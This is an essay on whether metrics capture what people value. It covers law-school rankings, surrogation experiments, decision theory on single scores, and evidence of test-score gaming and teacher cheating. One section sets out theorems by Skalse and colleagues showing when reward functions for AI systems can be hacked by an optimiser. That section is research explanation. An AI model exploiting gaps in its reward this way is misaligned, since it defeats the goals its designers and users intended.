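The case against scoring combines three claims that people can accept or reject separately: institutional metrics miss much of what people value, people's values shift towards the metrics, and the shift is bad.

The *US News & World Report* ranking of American law schools supports the first claim. According to Nguyen's summary of *Engines of Anxiety*, Espeland and Sauder's book on the ranking, law schools used to pursue different missions. Some concentrated on legal research, some on corporate law and some on serving local communities. Choosing between them made students think about what they wanted from a legal career.

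Suppose one student wants to work for poor tenants and another wants to work on mergers, and each of two schools suits one of them. The students should rank the schools in opposite orders, so any published ranking is wrong for at least one of them. Better data wouldn't help. In the case of Ben's essay, the teacher knew what a good essay was and the rubric missed it, whereas here the users of the metric want different things. (Whether one person's own values can fit on a single scale is a separate question.)

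Defenders of metrics can reply that people also miss a great deal without them. A student may feel that a school is a good fit because of a sunny day and a well-designed brochure. Metrics can also reveal failures that insiders would rather hide. Nguyen accepts this and gives the example of policing in New York, where nobody could tell which precincts were doing well until the city introduced clear figures for arrests and closed cases. At first, the figures exposed corruption and bias and helped to force them out. Officers later learned to improve the figures by discouraging people from reporting crimes, or by writing speeding tickets, which open and close a case at once. Nguyen admits that he learned the story from the television drama *The Wire*, so it is more an illustration than proof.

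The reply is a good answer to anyone who rejects a metric merely because it omits something, since the fair comparison is with the judgements people would otherwise make. Nguyen also grants that some quantities lose little when institutions standardise them. Everyone counts deaths in the same way, for example, though nobody agrees on how to count mental health. But the reply is a reason to use metrics to check on institutions, not to adopt one as a goal in life.

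### Do people's values really change?

Espeland and Sauder based their account of the law schools on more than 200 interviews with students, deans and other staff, and on online discussions among prospective students. They found that the rankings came to dominate most students' choices. A school that kept a distinctive mission usually fell in the rankings, and its donations and applications then dropped sharply. They report that most schools gave up their original missions and reorganised admissions and teaching around the ranking formula. The factors that mattered most were the grades and admission test scores of new students and the employment rate of graduates.

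The pressure is constant because a school can rise only if another falls. *Rating the Rankings* (Contexts, 2009), an article on the same research, reports that schools spent heavily on improving their numbers whether or not the spending had any educational merit. In *Do Rankings Matter?*, Sauder and Lancaster found from 1996 to 2003 admissions data that a school's rank affected both who applied and whom the school admitted. Because the intake counts towards the next ranking, a small and possibly random difference between two schools could grow into a real one.

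All of this could happen without anyone's values changing. A dean who loses donors when the school drops five places has a reason to chase the ranking, and Nguyen agrees that the schools may only be responding to bad incentives. He thinks the students are a clearer case of value capture, because Espeland and Sauder found that most of them seemed to care about rank for its own sake. That evidence is weaker than he suggests, because employers care about rank too, and a student who seems to value it for its own sake may simply want a job.

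Accounting researchers have tried to separate the two explanations by experiment. They study *surrogation*, which is treating a measure as if it were the thing it stands for. For example, a manager whose job is to satisfy customers may come to believe that customer survey scores are customer satisfaction. *Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) reports two experiments that compared people paid on a single measure of a company's strategic goal with people paid on several measures of the same goal. Surrogation was more common with a single measure. It persisted when the researchers removed the incentive pay, and when maximising the measure meant giving up money, so the desire for money can't be the whole explanation.

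An experiment in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation* (Akinyele, 2019) shows why those extra conditions matter. Eighty people recruited online imagined that they managed a town's water plant and chose among nine cheaper ways of treating the water, all within the accepted safety range but possibly worse for water quality. Half received a fixed payment worth $5, and the other half received a fifth of the plant's savings, converted from an experimental currency. On the nine-point scale, where a higher number meant more surrogation, the average choice was 4.56 with fixed pay and 6.98 with performance pay, a large gap of about one standard deviation. But the people on performance pay earned more by saving more, so they may have chosen the money while knowing that savings weren't the same as good water. Telling participants that the town council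 was rigid or flexible made no significant difference (6.03 against 5.58).

The study *Surrogation* removes this ambiguity by taking pay out of the experiment. It found that the presence of a measure was enough to make managers surrogate, which supports Ridgway's remark about informational measures. It also found support for the theory that surrogating takes less mental effort. A brain-imaging experiment, *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, fits this theory. Brain regions that respond more to concrete words than to abstract ones also responded more to phrases about measures than to phrases about strategy. Measures may be easier to think about, though brain activity can't reveal what people value.

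Nguyen's own explanation is similar. People tend to believe what they can process easily, and numbers are familiar to almost everyone. A numerical goal also relieves people of hard choices between, say, work and family, and makes them easy for others to understand. Nguyen finds it hard to justify his yo-yoing hobby at dinner parties, but notes that he could explain it in seconds if he were trying to beat a record.

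Pay may also work more slowly, by changing people's behaviour first and their beliefs afterwards. The accounting researcher Jeremiah Bentley found that people who had skewed their decisions towards a measure they were paid on then believed more strongly that it drove the real outcome, possibly to avoid feeling inconsistent. Letting people explain their decisions in words reduced both the skew and the change in belief.

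These experiments make a good case that people confuse measures with goals even when they gain nothing by it. But this confusion, surrogation, is a mistaken belief, whereas value capture is a change in what someone wants. A manager who confuses survey scores with satisfaction may still want satisfied customers, and may change course when somebody points out the difference. That is close to Nguyen's application capture and well short of no longer caring about customers. A short experiment also can't show what ten years of journal rankings do to a philosopher. The evidence for lasting changes in values is still mostly interviews, observation and personal accounts like Nguyen's.

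### Is the change bad?

Values change all the time, and most people get theirs from parents, friends and teachers, so Nguyen needs to explain what is wrong with getting them from a step counter. An earlier version of his paper argued that value capture violates autonomy. He dropped that argument after reading feminist philosophers who criticise idealised pictures of autonomy, and he is still unsure whether a better version exists.

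His present argument, which is about fit, draws on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who holds that people learn what to value by trying out goals and noticing how their lives go. Interest and enjoyment suggest that a goal suits them, and boredom suggests that it doesn't. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he adopted the usual aim of moving up the difficulty scale and was miserable. He flourished once he looked for elegant climbs instead and tried to do them as delicately as he could. People who adopt an institution's metric as it stands, even willingly, skip this adjustment. They can't change how the device counts steps or how the magazine ranks law schools, so they can only accept the metric whole or reject it.

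Many people adopt a score willingly. They buy a step counter because they know that they should walk more and that a score will get them out of the house, and Nguyen agrees that this often works. He says that people see the benefits of value capture more clearly than its drawbacks, not that it is always wrong. For someone who would otherwise spend the evening on the sofa, a crude goal that gets them walking may well be better than a subtle one that doesn't.

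Nguyen's stories also suggest that the damage can correct itself. He was miserable when he climbed for difficulty and bored when he wrote for the journal rankings, and he abandoned both goals. If captured people still get Millgram's kind of feedback, the harm from a badly fitting metric may be temporary. But Nguyen lost ten years to the rankings, and abandoning them looked likely to end his career. An employee who ignores the company's performance indicators may lose the job. The argument from fit is therefore strongest where a metric is hard to escape, and much weaker for a gadget that its owner can stop using.

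A more serious difficulty is that values can fit a group perfectly and be unfair to everyone else. Suppose a university department admits students on its own finely tuned sense of promise, and the students it judges promising resemble the professors' children. The department may flourish, so the argument from fit gives no reason to object. But an applicant from an unknown school would be better off if the department cared more about grades. Porter's point about distrust applies here too. Sometimes a metric is meant to remove context, because that context includes personal connections.

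Shared numbers also help strangers work together. Nguyen thinks precise common targets are worth their drawbacks for cutting carbon emissions or raising vaccination rates, where millions of people with little in common have to act together. He sees much less to gain from a common standard for fitness, music or family life. He proposes *value federalism*, by analogy with countries that make some laws nationally and others locally. People would pursue some values at the largest scale, some in small communities and some alone, and would keep the large-scale metrics from spreading into the rest of life.

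*The Score* adds a comparison with games, which narrow people's goals even more than institutions do. A basketball score omits almost everything about how a team played, yet trying to raise it can be a joy. Players can adopt the goal for an evening and then drop it, and many want to win only because trying to win is absorbing. One reviewer of *The Score* quotes Nguyen's view that games can teach "the distinction between goals and purposes". If he is right about games, the harm a metric does must depend on whether people can set the score aside, and not on lost information, since game scores lose so much of it.

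Nguyen has tried to give his students some of that control. In his class on ethics and technology, they now design their grading system and assignments democratically. He says the system they built was quite good, but he cares more about the arguments they had over what education and grades are for. The surrogation experiments suggest that making the choice matters more than discussing it. In a follow-up by Choi, Hecht and Tayler, *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), managers who helped to select a strategy surrogated less, while merely taking part in the discussion didn't seem to help.

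## Must a single number lose anything that matters for choice?

A single number can lose information about outcomes and still rank them correctly. Suppose a teacher judges essays on argument and style, each from 0 to 10, and cares only about the sum. If the mark is that sum, there are 121 possible combinations but only 21 marks, so nobody can recover the combination from the mark. But all the essays marked 10 are equally good, and the marks put every pair of essays in the teacher's order. So the compression argument is wrong to conclude that outcomes of very different worth must get the same score or be ranked in the wrong order just because the target depends on many features and the metric is one number.

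A single mark can also represent a more awkward preference. If the teacher always ranks the better argument first and uses style only to break ties, the formula 11 × argument + style puts all 121 combinations in the right order. So whether a score loses anything that matters for choice depends on whether the options can be given numbers that preserve their ranking, not on how many features they have.

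### Which rankings fit on a line

A single score for each option can represent any ranking of finitely many options, provided the ranking is complete and consistent. A ranking is complete if, for any two options, one is better or they are equally good. It is consistent if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is at least as good as C. Each option's score can then be the number of options worse than it. An endless list needs a different method, because an option may have infinitely many worse ones. Dean's course notes, *Utility Maximization 2*, take the options one at a time and give each a number that fits the ranking so far. This always works because there is another number between any two.

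The economist Gerard Debreu showed in 1954 that some rankings over a continuous range of options have no such score. The teacher's second rule is an example, once argument and style can take any value instead of only whole numbers. Economists call such a ranking *lexicographic*, because it works like alphabetical order. Dean's proof compares two essays at each level of argument, one with style 1 and one with style 2. The second would have to score higher, leaving a gap between their scores. Gaps for different levels of argument couldn't overlap, because an essay with a better argument and style 1 must outscore one with a worse argument and style 2. Every gap contains a fraction, so each level of argument would need its own fraction. There are too few fractions for this, because all the fractions can be put in a numbered list and the points on a continuous scale can't.

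Debreu also proved that a complete and consistent ranking of ordinary measurable quantities can be represented by a single score if a small enough change in the options never reverses a clear preference.

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) cite lexicographic rankings as a reason to doubt that one number can express every goal. This objection matters little in practice when outcomes are certain, because any real marking scheme stops at some number of decimal places, so a version of 11 × argument + style still works.

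### Why the right order is not enough under risk

Pupils have to decide how to write an essay without knowing how it will turn out. Suppose there are three possible results:

| Essay | True value | Mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failure | 0 | 0 |
| Competent but dull | 1 | 9 |
| Brilliant | 10 | 10 |

The marks are in the right order. Suppose a pupil can either write to a formula, which will certainly produce the dull essay, or try something ambitious, which is equally likely to fail or be brilliant. The ambitious attempt is worth 5 on average and the dull essay only 1, so the teacher would want the pupil to try it. But the ambitious attempt's average mark is also 5, while the dull essay gets a 9, so a pupil who wants marks writes to the formula. Choosing by marks and choosing by worth lead to different decisions whenever the chance of brilliance is between 10% and 90%.

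This is a mistake only if the sizes of the true values mean something. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave them a meaning by considering how people rank gambles. A true value of 1 here means that the teacher would be equally happy with the dull essay and with a gamble that has a 10% chance of a brilliant essay and a 90% chance of a failure. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a ranking of gambles comes from averaging such values exactly when it meets four conditions. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, explain them with apples, bananas and chocolate:

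- Completeness: the person has a view about any two gambles, even if the view is that they are equally good.
- Transitivity: preferences don't go round in circles.
- Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to the same toss for a banana or chocolate, however the coin is weighted.
- Continuity: if an apple is better than a banana and a banana is better than chocolate, some weighting of the coin makes a toss for an apple or chocolate exactly as good as the banana.

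The resulting values are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, as with temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. A metric therefore ranks all gambles correctly only if it equals the true value times a positive constant, plus another constant. A metric that gives the same score to outcomes of different worth can't do this. For example, a pass/fail grade that passes both dull and brilliant essays never ranks a worse essay above a better one, but it can rank gambles wrongly. If an ambitious attempt has a 90% chance of brilliance and a 10% chance of failure, a pupil who only wants to pass will write the dull essay, which is sure to pass.

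Lexicographic preferences violate the continuity condition, even with only three outcomes. A taxi company that cares about speed only when two options are equally safe would refuse to save a passenger an hour if this raised the risk of a crash by one in a trillion. No averaged score can express this preference, because if an hour has any value on the scale, a small enough risk is worth taking to save it. However, hardly anyone follows such a rule consistently, because every trip carries some risk of a crash and the company would have to stop running taxis.

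### Randomised behaviour and safe substitutes

The pupil's gamble also helps to explain a theorem by Skalse and colleagues. They proved that if a system can follow any *policy* (a rule for choosing actions), including randomised ones, every metric can be hacked unless it ranks all policies as the target does or rates them all the same.

The proof is short for systems that can toss a coin at the start and stick to the result. Suppose the true reward and the metric are unhackable and neither rates every policy the same. Then some policy is best by both and some policy is worst by both. By the true reward, any third policy is exactly as good as a coin toss that picks the best policy with some probability α and the worst otherwise. By the metric, it is as good as such a toss with some probability β. If α and β differ, a toss with a probability halfway between them is better than the third policy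 by one measure and worse by the other, which unhackability rules out. So α and β must be equal for every policy, and both measures give the same ranking. For the dull essay, α is 0.1 and β is 0.9, and the ambitious attempt, with its even odds, is the toss halfway between them.

Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for systems that make a new choice at every step, though the proof is longer. The result also holds if the system uses only policies that score close to the maximum, or only policies that nearly always take the same action in a given situation.

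A reward can omit more without becoming hackable when the list of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. Suppose the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. A reward of 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is then unhackable. The robot may neglect the kitchen, but a change that earns more reward never lowers the true total. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning only the attic earns more than cleaning both other rooms. Roughly, a reward can safely omit details if all of them together matter no more than any single detail it includes.

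This safety disappears if the robot can randomise. Cleaning only the attic every day earns 1 and is truly worth 1. Cleaning the kitchen every day and the attic on a random nine days out of ten earns 0.9 but is truly worth 1.9, on average.

Skalse and colleagues' original theorem stated that every reward function has an imperfect but useful unhackable substitute, as long as the list of policies is finite and at least two of them behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects this. With only two policies, a metric can order them correctly, order them wrongly or tie them, and none of these makes it an imperfect but useful substitute. Longer lists have the same problem if the policies all lie on one line when plotted by how often they take each action in each situation. The paper calls the correction minor, since most lists easily avoid the problem.

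Even when a safe substitute exists, it may not treat as equal the policies that a designer would like it to. Skalse and colleagues give an example with two situations and two actions in each, which makes four policies without randomisation. For each ranking of the four that a reward function can produce, a useful simplification can tie exactly one pair. Which pair depends on the ranking, and in one case the simplification can tie the worst two but not the middle two.

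Unhackability is a very strict standard, perhaps too strict, as Skalse and colleagues admit. A dishwashing reward counts as hackable if the robot could solve climate change but leave a few plates dirty, though no robot is likely to discover how while learning to wash dishes. Ranking two options wrongly also does no harm if the optimiser can get something better than both. For example, a pupil who could write a brilliant essay at will would do so under either scale in the table.

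*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* considers a related problem, in which an AI system plans with an inaccurate model of the world. It proposes a graded standard that ignores disagreements below a chosen tolerance. The same idea works for metrics. If every policy's average score is within 1 point of its true value, the highest-scoring policy is at most 2 points worse than the best one, because the metric may overrate the chosen policy by 1 and underrate the best by 1. An imperfect metric can therefore be good enough, but it has to be nearly right everywhere, including for behaviour that nobody has thought of.

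### Options that resist ranking

All these theorems assume that a complete ranking exists. Many philosophers doubt this because of an example from Joseph Raz, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*. Someone could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. They don't seem equally good either, because then a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, and it doesn't seem to be. No score can reproduce this pattern. If law and music score the same, the improved legal career scores higher than music, and if they score differently, one of them ranks as better. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies this to AI, concluding that a reward function can encode only goals without such incomparable options.

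Some philosophers reply that either one career is better or the two are equal, and the person just doesn't know which. A perfect score would then exist even if nobody knew it. John Broome and others think that "better" is vague in the way "bald" is, so there may be no definite answer. Ruth Chang thinks the two careers can be compared even though neither is better and they aren't equal. She calls this relation being *on a par*. If she is right, a single score leaves out a real relation between the careers.

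Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, also distinguishes incommensurability from incomparability, which people often confuse. Two options are incommensurable if no common unit measures the value of both. They are incomparable if neither is better and no other comparison between them holds. A donation to Oxfam can be morally better than a new car even if no unit measures the value of both. A metric needs no unit if it only ranks options whose results are certain. Under risk it needs one, because it then matters whether the dull essay scores 1 or 9. Chang concludes that expected utility and cost–benefit analysis are at best crude heuristics.

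For a single decision, though, a score can still pick a justified option when some options can't be compared. The economist Amartya Sen's standard for a justified choice requires only that the chosen option isn't worse than another available one. Suppose each option gets one point for every option that is worse than it. A better option then always gets more points than a worse one, even if many pairs have no ranking, so the top scorer on a finite list is never worse than anything else on it. In Raz's example, the improved legal career scores 1, while the original legal career and the musical career score 0.

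The score loses the fact that music was also a reasonable choice. This hardly matters to one person who would have been happy either way. But if a careers service used the score to advise thousands of people, it would recommend law to all of them.

Following a score can also keep people from losing money through a series of choices that each look justified. Someone who treats the careers as incomparable might leave music for a slightly inferior legal career, leave that for an inferior musical career, and then pay to get the original musical career back. Broome replies that people can avoid this by standing by their earlier choices, and Chang replies that they can commit themselves to one option.

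A puzzle by the philosopher Caspar Hare also supports scoring. In option X, a coin toss gives someone the legal career on heads and the musical career on tails, with a small bonus either way. Option Y swaps the two careers and has no bonus. However the coin lands, the result of X is no better than the result of Y, because a small bonus isn't enough to make one career better than the other. Yet both options offer an even chance of each career, and only X adds a bonus. Hare thinks people should choose X, and any score that counts the bonus ranks X higher.

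Raz has another example in which scoring is itself the problem. Most people would be indignant if someone offered them money to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thinks refusing to weigh companionship against money is part of what makes such a relationship possible. If so, the harm comes from putting any price on companionship, as in value capture, and a more accurate price wouldn't help.

### The dispute over scalar reward

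AI researchers have had a similar argument about reinforcement learning. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single reward signal. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, makes the separate claim that maximising reward in a rich environment is enough to produce most or all of the abilities we associate with intelligence. For instance, a squirrel that minimises its hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and bluff its rivals. The paper also holds that a single reward can represent a wide variety of goals, including weighted combinations of objectives.

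Vamplew and colleagues object that maximising a weighted sum can never select some compromises. Suppose a taxi can score 10 for safety and 0 for speed, 0 for safety and 10 for speed, or 4 for each. If the weights add up to 1, the compromise gets 4 and the better of the two extremes gets at least 5, so the compromise always loses. But this problem comes from using a weighted sum. If the two scores are multiplied instead, the compromise wins with 16, because each extreme gets 0.

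They also argue that animals have no single objective, since food is worth more to a hungry animal and water to a thirsty one. That doesn't rule out a single number either, because the number can depend on how hungry or thirsty the animal is.

A limit on an average is harder to express with a single number. Suppose the taxi company wants to save as much time as possible while keeping the average risk per trip to at most 1 unit. Route A saves 2 minutes at a risk of 1, route B saves 6 minutes at a risk of 2, and route C saves nothing and has no risk. The company prefers A to B because B exceeds the limit. But if half of all trips have to use C, it prefers B for the other half, because the average saving is then 3 minutes instead of 1 and the average risk is exactly 1. This reversal breaks the independence condition. Bowling and colleagues show that such limits can also break continuity. To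 use a single number, the company would have to replace the limit with a rule that subtracts a fixed number of minutes for each unit of risk.

Bowling and colleagues prove that the reward hypothesis, as they interpret it, holds if and only if a goal meets the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and a fifth one. The four conditions make it possible to assign a value to a whole history of events. A trainer could reward each step with the change in this value, but might have to remember the entire history to calculate it. The fifth condition allows a reward that depends only on the latest step. In its simplest form, the condition is that if two futures are equally likely and an extra step has to come before one of them, it doesn't matter which one.

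A night guard who should never take the same route two nights in a row breaks this condition, because the value of tonight's route depends on last night's. A single number can still represent the guard's goal if the reward can depend on last night's route. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) reaches the related conclusion that, without an extra condition called additivity, summed rewards may not be enough, and the system may also need a signal that multiplies later rewards.

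Vamplew and colleagues' practical arguments are stronger. If a system keeps separate scores for safety, speed and energy use, its supervisors can see which trade-off it made and can change the priorities later without retraining it from scratch. But the system still has to combine or rank the scores to make a choice, and a list of scores can omit things just as a single score can.

### Why a perfect number is hard to write down

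These theorems offer little help to anyone who has to write a metric. A teacher can score each essay in a finite list by counting the essays worse than it, but only after ranking them, and a teacher who had already read every essay closely enough to rank them wouldn't need a rubric. Similarly, *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* notes that a designer can specify any fixed behaviour by giving +1 for the desired action and −1 for anything else, but only if the designer already knows the desired action in every situation. Bowling and colleagues' efficient algorithm for constructing a reward function also starts from complete preferences. Vamplew and colleagues point out that even if a squirrel's behaviour does maximise a single reward for survival, knowing this wouldn't help anyone build a reward that made a robot behave like a squirrel.

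Rewarding only a narrow task doesn't avoid the difficulty. Skalse and colleagues point out that a reward for one task, such as cleaning, is also an imperfect substitute for everything else people care about. Their theorem implies that such a reward is hackable unless it encodes those wider values too, and nobody knows how many bits that would take.

The first step of the compression argument therefore holds only in a weaker form. For anyone whose preferences meet the conditions, a number exists that loses nothing relevant to choice. Real metrics rank outcomes wrongly because the people who write them can't list all their preferences in advance or measure everything they know they want.

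## Do people exploit what is left out? Evidence from exams and judged sport

An exam samples a subject, and a judge's mark reflects only parts of a performance. These gaps do damage only if somebody finds and gains by exploiting them. Both fields have long records of this, and in schools researchers can sometimes measure learning separately from the exam. Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, list inflated scores, triage (concentrating on the pupils whose results will count), a narrowed curriculum and cheating among the side effects of judging American schools by test scores. They also warn that a test's good record in low-stakes use doesn't justify using it when the stakes are high.

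### Comparing a rewarded test with an unrewarded one

In *A Measured Approach* (Koretz, 2008), the education researcher Daniel Koretz explains score inflation with the example of a magazine that chooses its interns by testing them on 40 words. The typical applicant knows thousands of words, but 40 well-chosen ones are enough to compare applicants. Then someone stops each applicant on the way in and teaches them the 40 words. Nearly everyone now gets a high score, and the remaining differences depend on who paid attention to the lesson. The 40 words no longer represent the thousands that the test left out.

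School tests leave out whole topics. The National Academy of Sciences' *Incentives and Test-Based Accountability in Education* (2011) gives the example of a mathematics test that covers three-quarters of the year's material. If teachers shift their time so that pupils learn 10% more of the tested material and 30% less of the rest, total learning is unchanged (0.75 × 1.1 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 1), but the test shows a 10% improvement.

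Koretz calls this *reallocation* and distinguishes it from *coaching*, which exploits details of the test itself. For example, pupils who learn to eliminate wrong multiple-choice answers can pick the right solution to equations they couldn't solve on a blank page. Coaching therefore makes the score a bad guide even to the tested topics, while reallocation only makes it a bad guide to the others.

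Researchers estimate how much of a gain is real by comparing it with the gain on a second test of the same subject that carries no reward. In the United States, they usually use the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to samples of pupils. If scores rise by 0.4 standard deviations on a state's test and 0.1 on NAEP, about a quarter of the gain carries over. The rest may still be real, because the state may teach and test things that NAEP omits. Pupils also try less hard when nothing is at stake, but this affects the comparison only if the difference in effort changes over time.

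Koretz and Barron (1998) made this comparison in Kentucky, where the state rewarded and penalised schools for their results on its own test, KIRIS. The state had designed KIRIS partly to match NAEP's framework, so real gains should have appeared on both tests. Cech (2008) reports in *Testing Expert Sees ‘Illusions of Progress’ Under NCLB* that Koretz told a meeting that fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on KIRIS but fell slightly on NAEP between 1992 and 1994. In mathematics, according to the National Academy of Sciences, NAEP scores rose only about a quarter as much as KIRIS scores. Other states without Kentucky's programme had similar NAEP gains, so the incentives may not have caused even this smaller rise. High-school pupils' large gains on KIRIS also did not appear in their college admission test results.

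In a survey of Kentucky teachers, over half said that growing familiarity with KIRIS had contributed a great deal to their school's gains, and over half said the same of practice tests. Only 16% said broad improvements in knowledge and skill had contributed that much.

Teachers quickly learn what tends to appear on a test. Average scores on a new state test tend to rise for three or four years and then level off. When the state changes the test, scores start rising again on the new one and fall on the old one. In one large district, researchers gave pupils the old test four years after it was replaced and found that scores on it had dropped, while scores on the new test had risen.

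Brian Jacob's *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2005) describes a similar audit in Chicago. In 1996 the city began putting schools with low reading scores on probation, and soon afterwards it made pupils in some grades repeat the year if they scored below a minimum. Jacob compared scores with their earlier trend and with those in other large Midwestern cities. Mathematics and reading scores on the test used for these decisions rose by roughly 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations by 2000. Younger pupils made no comparable gain on the state's own test, which had low stakes for Chicago's schools. An analysis of individual questions suggested that test-specific skills and greater effort in the exam contributed to the gains. Teachers also spent less time on science and social studies, and schools placed more pupils in special education, where many of their scores didn't count.

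These audits clearly support the compression argument's claim that people find the omitted material, and they show it happening within a few years. But a score that rises four times as fast as learning is different from one that rises while learning falls. Kentucky's reading results come closest to the second pattern, though learning fell only slightly. The audits also may not be typical, since Koretz told the same meeting that officials had often refused researchers who asked to check a state's scores for inflation.

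### Teachers who changed the answers

Chicago's answer sheets also contained evidence of a cruder method, in which teachers or administrators changed pupils' answers or gave them the answers. In *Rotten Apples*, the economists Jacob and Levitt looked for classrooms where this had probably happened, using every answer that pupils in grades three to eight gave on the city's main test from 1993 to 2000.

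Their method combines two signs of cheating. One is a large jump in scores followed by a poor result the next year, because invented gains don't last. The measure is r² + (1 − s)², where r is the rank of a class's gain among all classes this year, as a fraction, and s is the rank of the same pupils' gain the next year. A class at the 95th percentile whose pupils drop to the 10th scores 0.90 + 0.81 = 1.71. If they drop only to the 60th, as they might after a year with an excellent teacher, the score is 1.06. The other sign is a strange pattern of answers, such as half a weak class giving the same correct answers to the five hardest questions. The two signs are largely unrelated in honest classrooms, so finding more classrooms with both than chance would produce suggests cheating.

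On this basis, someone cheated in about 4% to 5% of classrooms each year. The true figure is probably higher, because when Jacob and Levitt altered answer strings themselves to test the method, they failed to detect changes to six answers for half the class more than 40% of the time.

In 2002 the city let them check their suspicions by retesting over 100 classrooms a few weeks after the main exam, under conditions that ruled out cheating. The table gives average gains since the previous year, in points on the test's standard scale.

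| Classrooms | Reading, first test | Reading, retest | Mathematics, first test | Mathematics, retest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large gains and suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Suspicious answers without large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large gains without suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |

The suspected cheats lost most of their advantage, while the classes that Jacob and Levitt had judged to be well taught kept nearly all of theirs. The second row seems to show bad teaching hidden by cheating. Anyone who saw only the first set of mathematics scores would have ranked the suspected cheats and the good teachers almost equally.

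Cheating responded to the incentive. After the 1996 reforms, it rose sharply in low-achieving classrooms but not in average or better ones, which were in little danger of missing the thresholds. For a class one standard deviation below the mean, the probation policy added 0.43 percentage points to the chance of cheating on a given subject test, and the end of automatic promotion added about 0.65. These are large increases, since the average rate on the same strict definition was only 1.1%. Still, although cheating was an easy way to raise scores in every classroom, the method found no sign of it in most of them, including most of the low-achieving ones.

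### Pupils near the pass mark

A test can measure each pupil well and still produce a bad school metric. If a school's rating depends on how many pupils pass, it doesn't change when a pupil moves from far below the pass mark to just below it, or when a pupil who would have passed anyway improves. The fault is merging, since the rating treats all failures alike and all passes alike.

The National Academy of Sciences cites a study by Neal and Schanzenbach of Chicago pupils after the city adopted its own programme in 1996 and then came under the federal No Child Left Behind Act in 2002. Pupils in the middle of the range gained most, particularly those in the third and fourth tenths from the bottom. The top tenth gained little or nothing, and the bottom two tenths stayed the same or got worse. In Texas in the 1990s, pupils close to passing also improved most.

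English schools had the same incentive from 1992, when the government began to publish the share of each school's pupils who got at least five GCSEs (the exams that pupils sit at about 16) at grade C or better. Raising a pupil from D to C in a fifth subject improved the school's place in the league tables, but raising one from G to E or from B to A didn't. In *Rationing Education* (2000), David Gillborn and Deborah Youdell described two London secondary schools that had responded with what they called educational triage, giving extra support to pupils on the C/D borderline. Their fieldwork took place in the mid-1990s, so the schools had responded within a few years. Two schools can't establish how common the practice was, but the Chicago and Texas results suggest that it wasn't confined to London.

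In 2016 the government moved to a headline measure, Progress 8, that gives credit for every grade a pupil gains. Schools can now improve their results by raising grades at any level, not only at one boundary, but they still have reason to favour the subjects that count towards the measure.

### Essays that only a machine could like

Computer programs that mark essays rely on features that usually accompany good writing, such as length, rare vocabulary and varied sentences. To find gaps in this method, Les Perelman, who used to direct a writing programme at MIT, worked with a group of students in 2014 to build the Babel generator, which takes up to three keywords and produces grammatical nonsense full of long words. One commercial marking program gave a Babel essay about privacy 5.4 out of 6. The marking program e-rater also gave Perelman top marks for nonsense on a practice service for the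 GRE, an American graduate admission test.

The score left out whether the essay meant anything, and discovering this took very little skill. Around 2000, soon after e-rater was first used in a major exam, its developers invited outsiders to fool it, and one succeeded by repeating the same few paragraphs dozens of times. After Perelman's demonstration, the company behind e-rater developed a filter to detect Babel essays.

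Perelman was looking for an extreme case, and few exam candidates would have written pages of nonsense unprompted. His result therefore doesn't show how well e-rater marked ordinary candidates, and a program that agrees closely with human markers on ordinary essays can still fail on Babel's. A human also read each GRE essay, but the result means that if only a machine had marked them, any candidate willing to memorise pompous filler could have benefited.

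### Cases where pupils learned more

The best experiment on rewarding teachers for test scores points against abolishing such rewards, although the evidence so far might seem to favour doing so. Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman, in *Teacher Performance Pay* (2011), randomly assigned government primary schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh to a bonus programme or a control group. Teachers earned a bonus for each percentage point of improvement beyond the first five in their pupils' average mathematics and language scores. The average bonus was only about 3% of annual pay.

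After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in language. They did better on both routine questions and those that required understanding. They were also ahead by 0.11 in science and 0.18 in social studies, which earned teachers no bonus. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model, this happens when work on a rewarded task makes the unrewarded ones easier, as when learning to read gives a child a better chance of learning science. Many of the teachers had also been doing little before the programme, so they could add effort without taking it from other subjects. Observers found no significant difference in how often teachers turned up or how actively they taught, but in interviews teachers in the bonus schools reported giving more homework, extra classes and practice tests.

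The result doesn't hold in every poor school system. In an experiment in Kenya by Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010), prizes for teachers raised scores on the exams that determined the prizes, but there was no sign of a gain on an unrewarded exam. The teachers held more exam-preparation sessions but didn't otherwise change their teaching. A policy-maker who saw only the rewarded scores would have thought both programmes worked.

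In the United States, Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob's *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (2011) used NAEP, a national test, to avoid the problem of inflated state scores. The law required every state to judge schools by tests, which some states already did, so any effect should have been larger in the other states. By 2007, fourth-grade mathematics scores in those other states had risen by an extra 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move a median pupil to about the 59th percentile. Eighth-graders, especially the weaker ones, made some gains in mathematics, but reading didn't improve in either grade.

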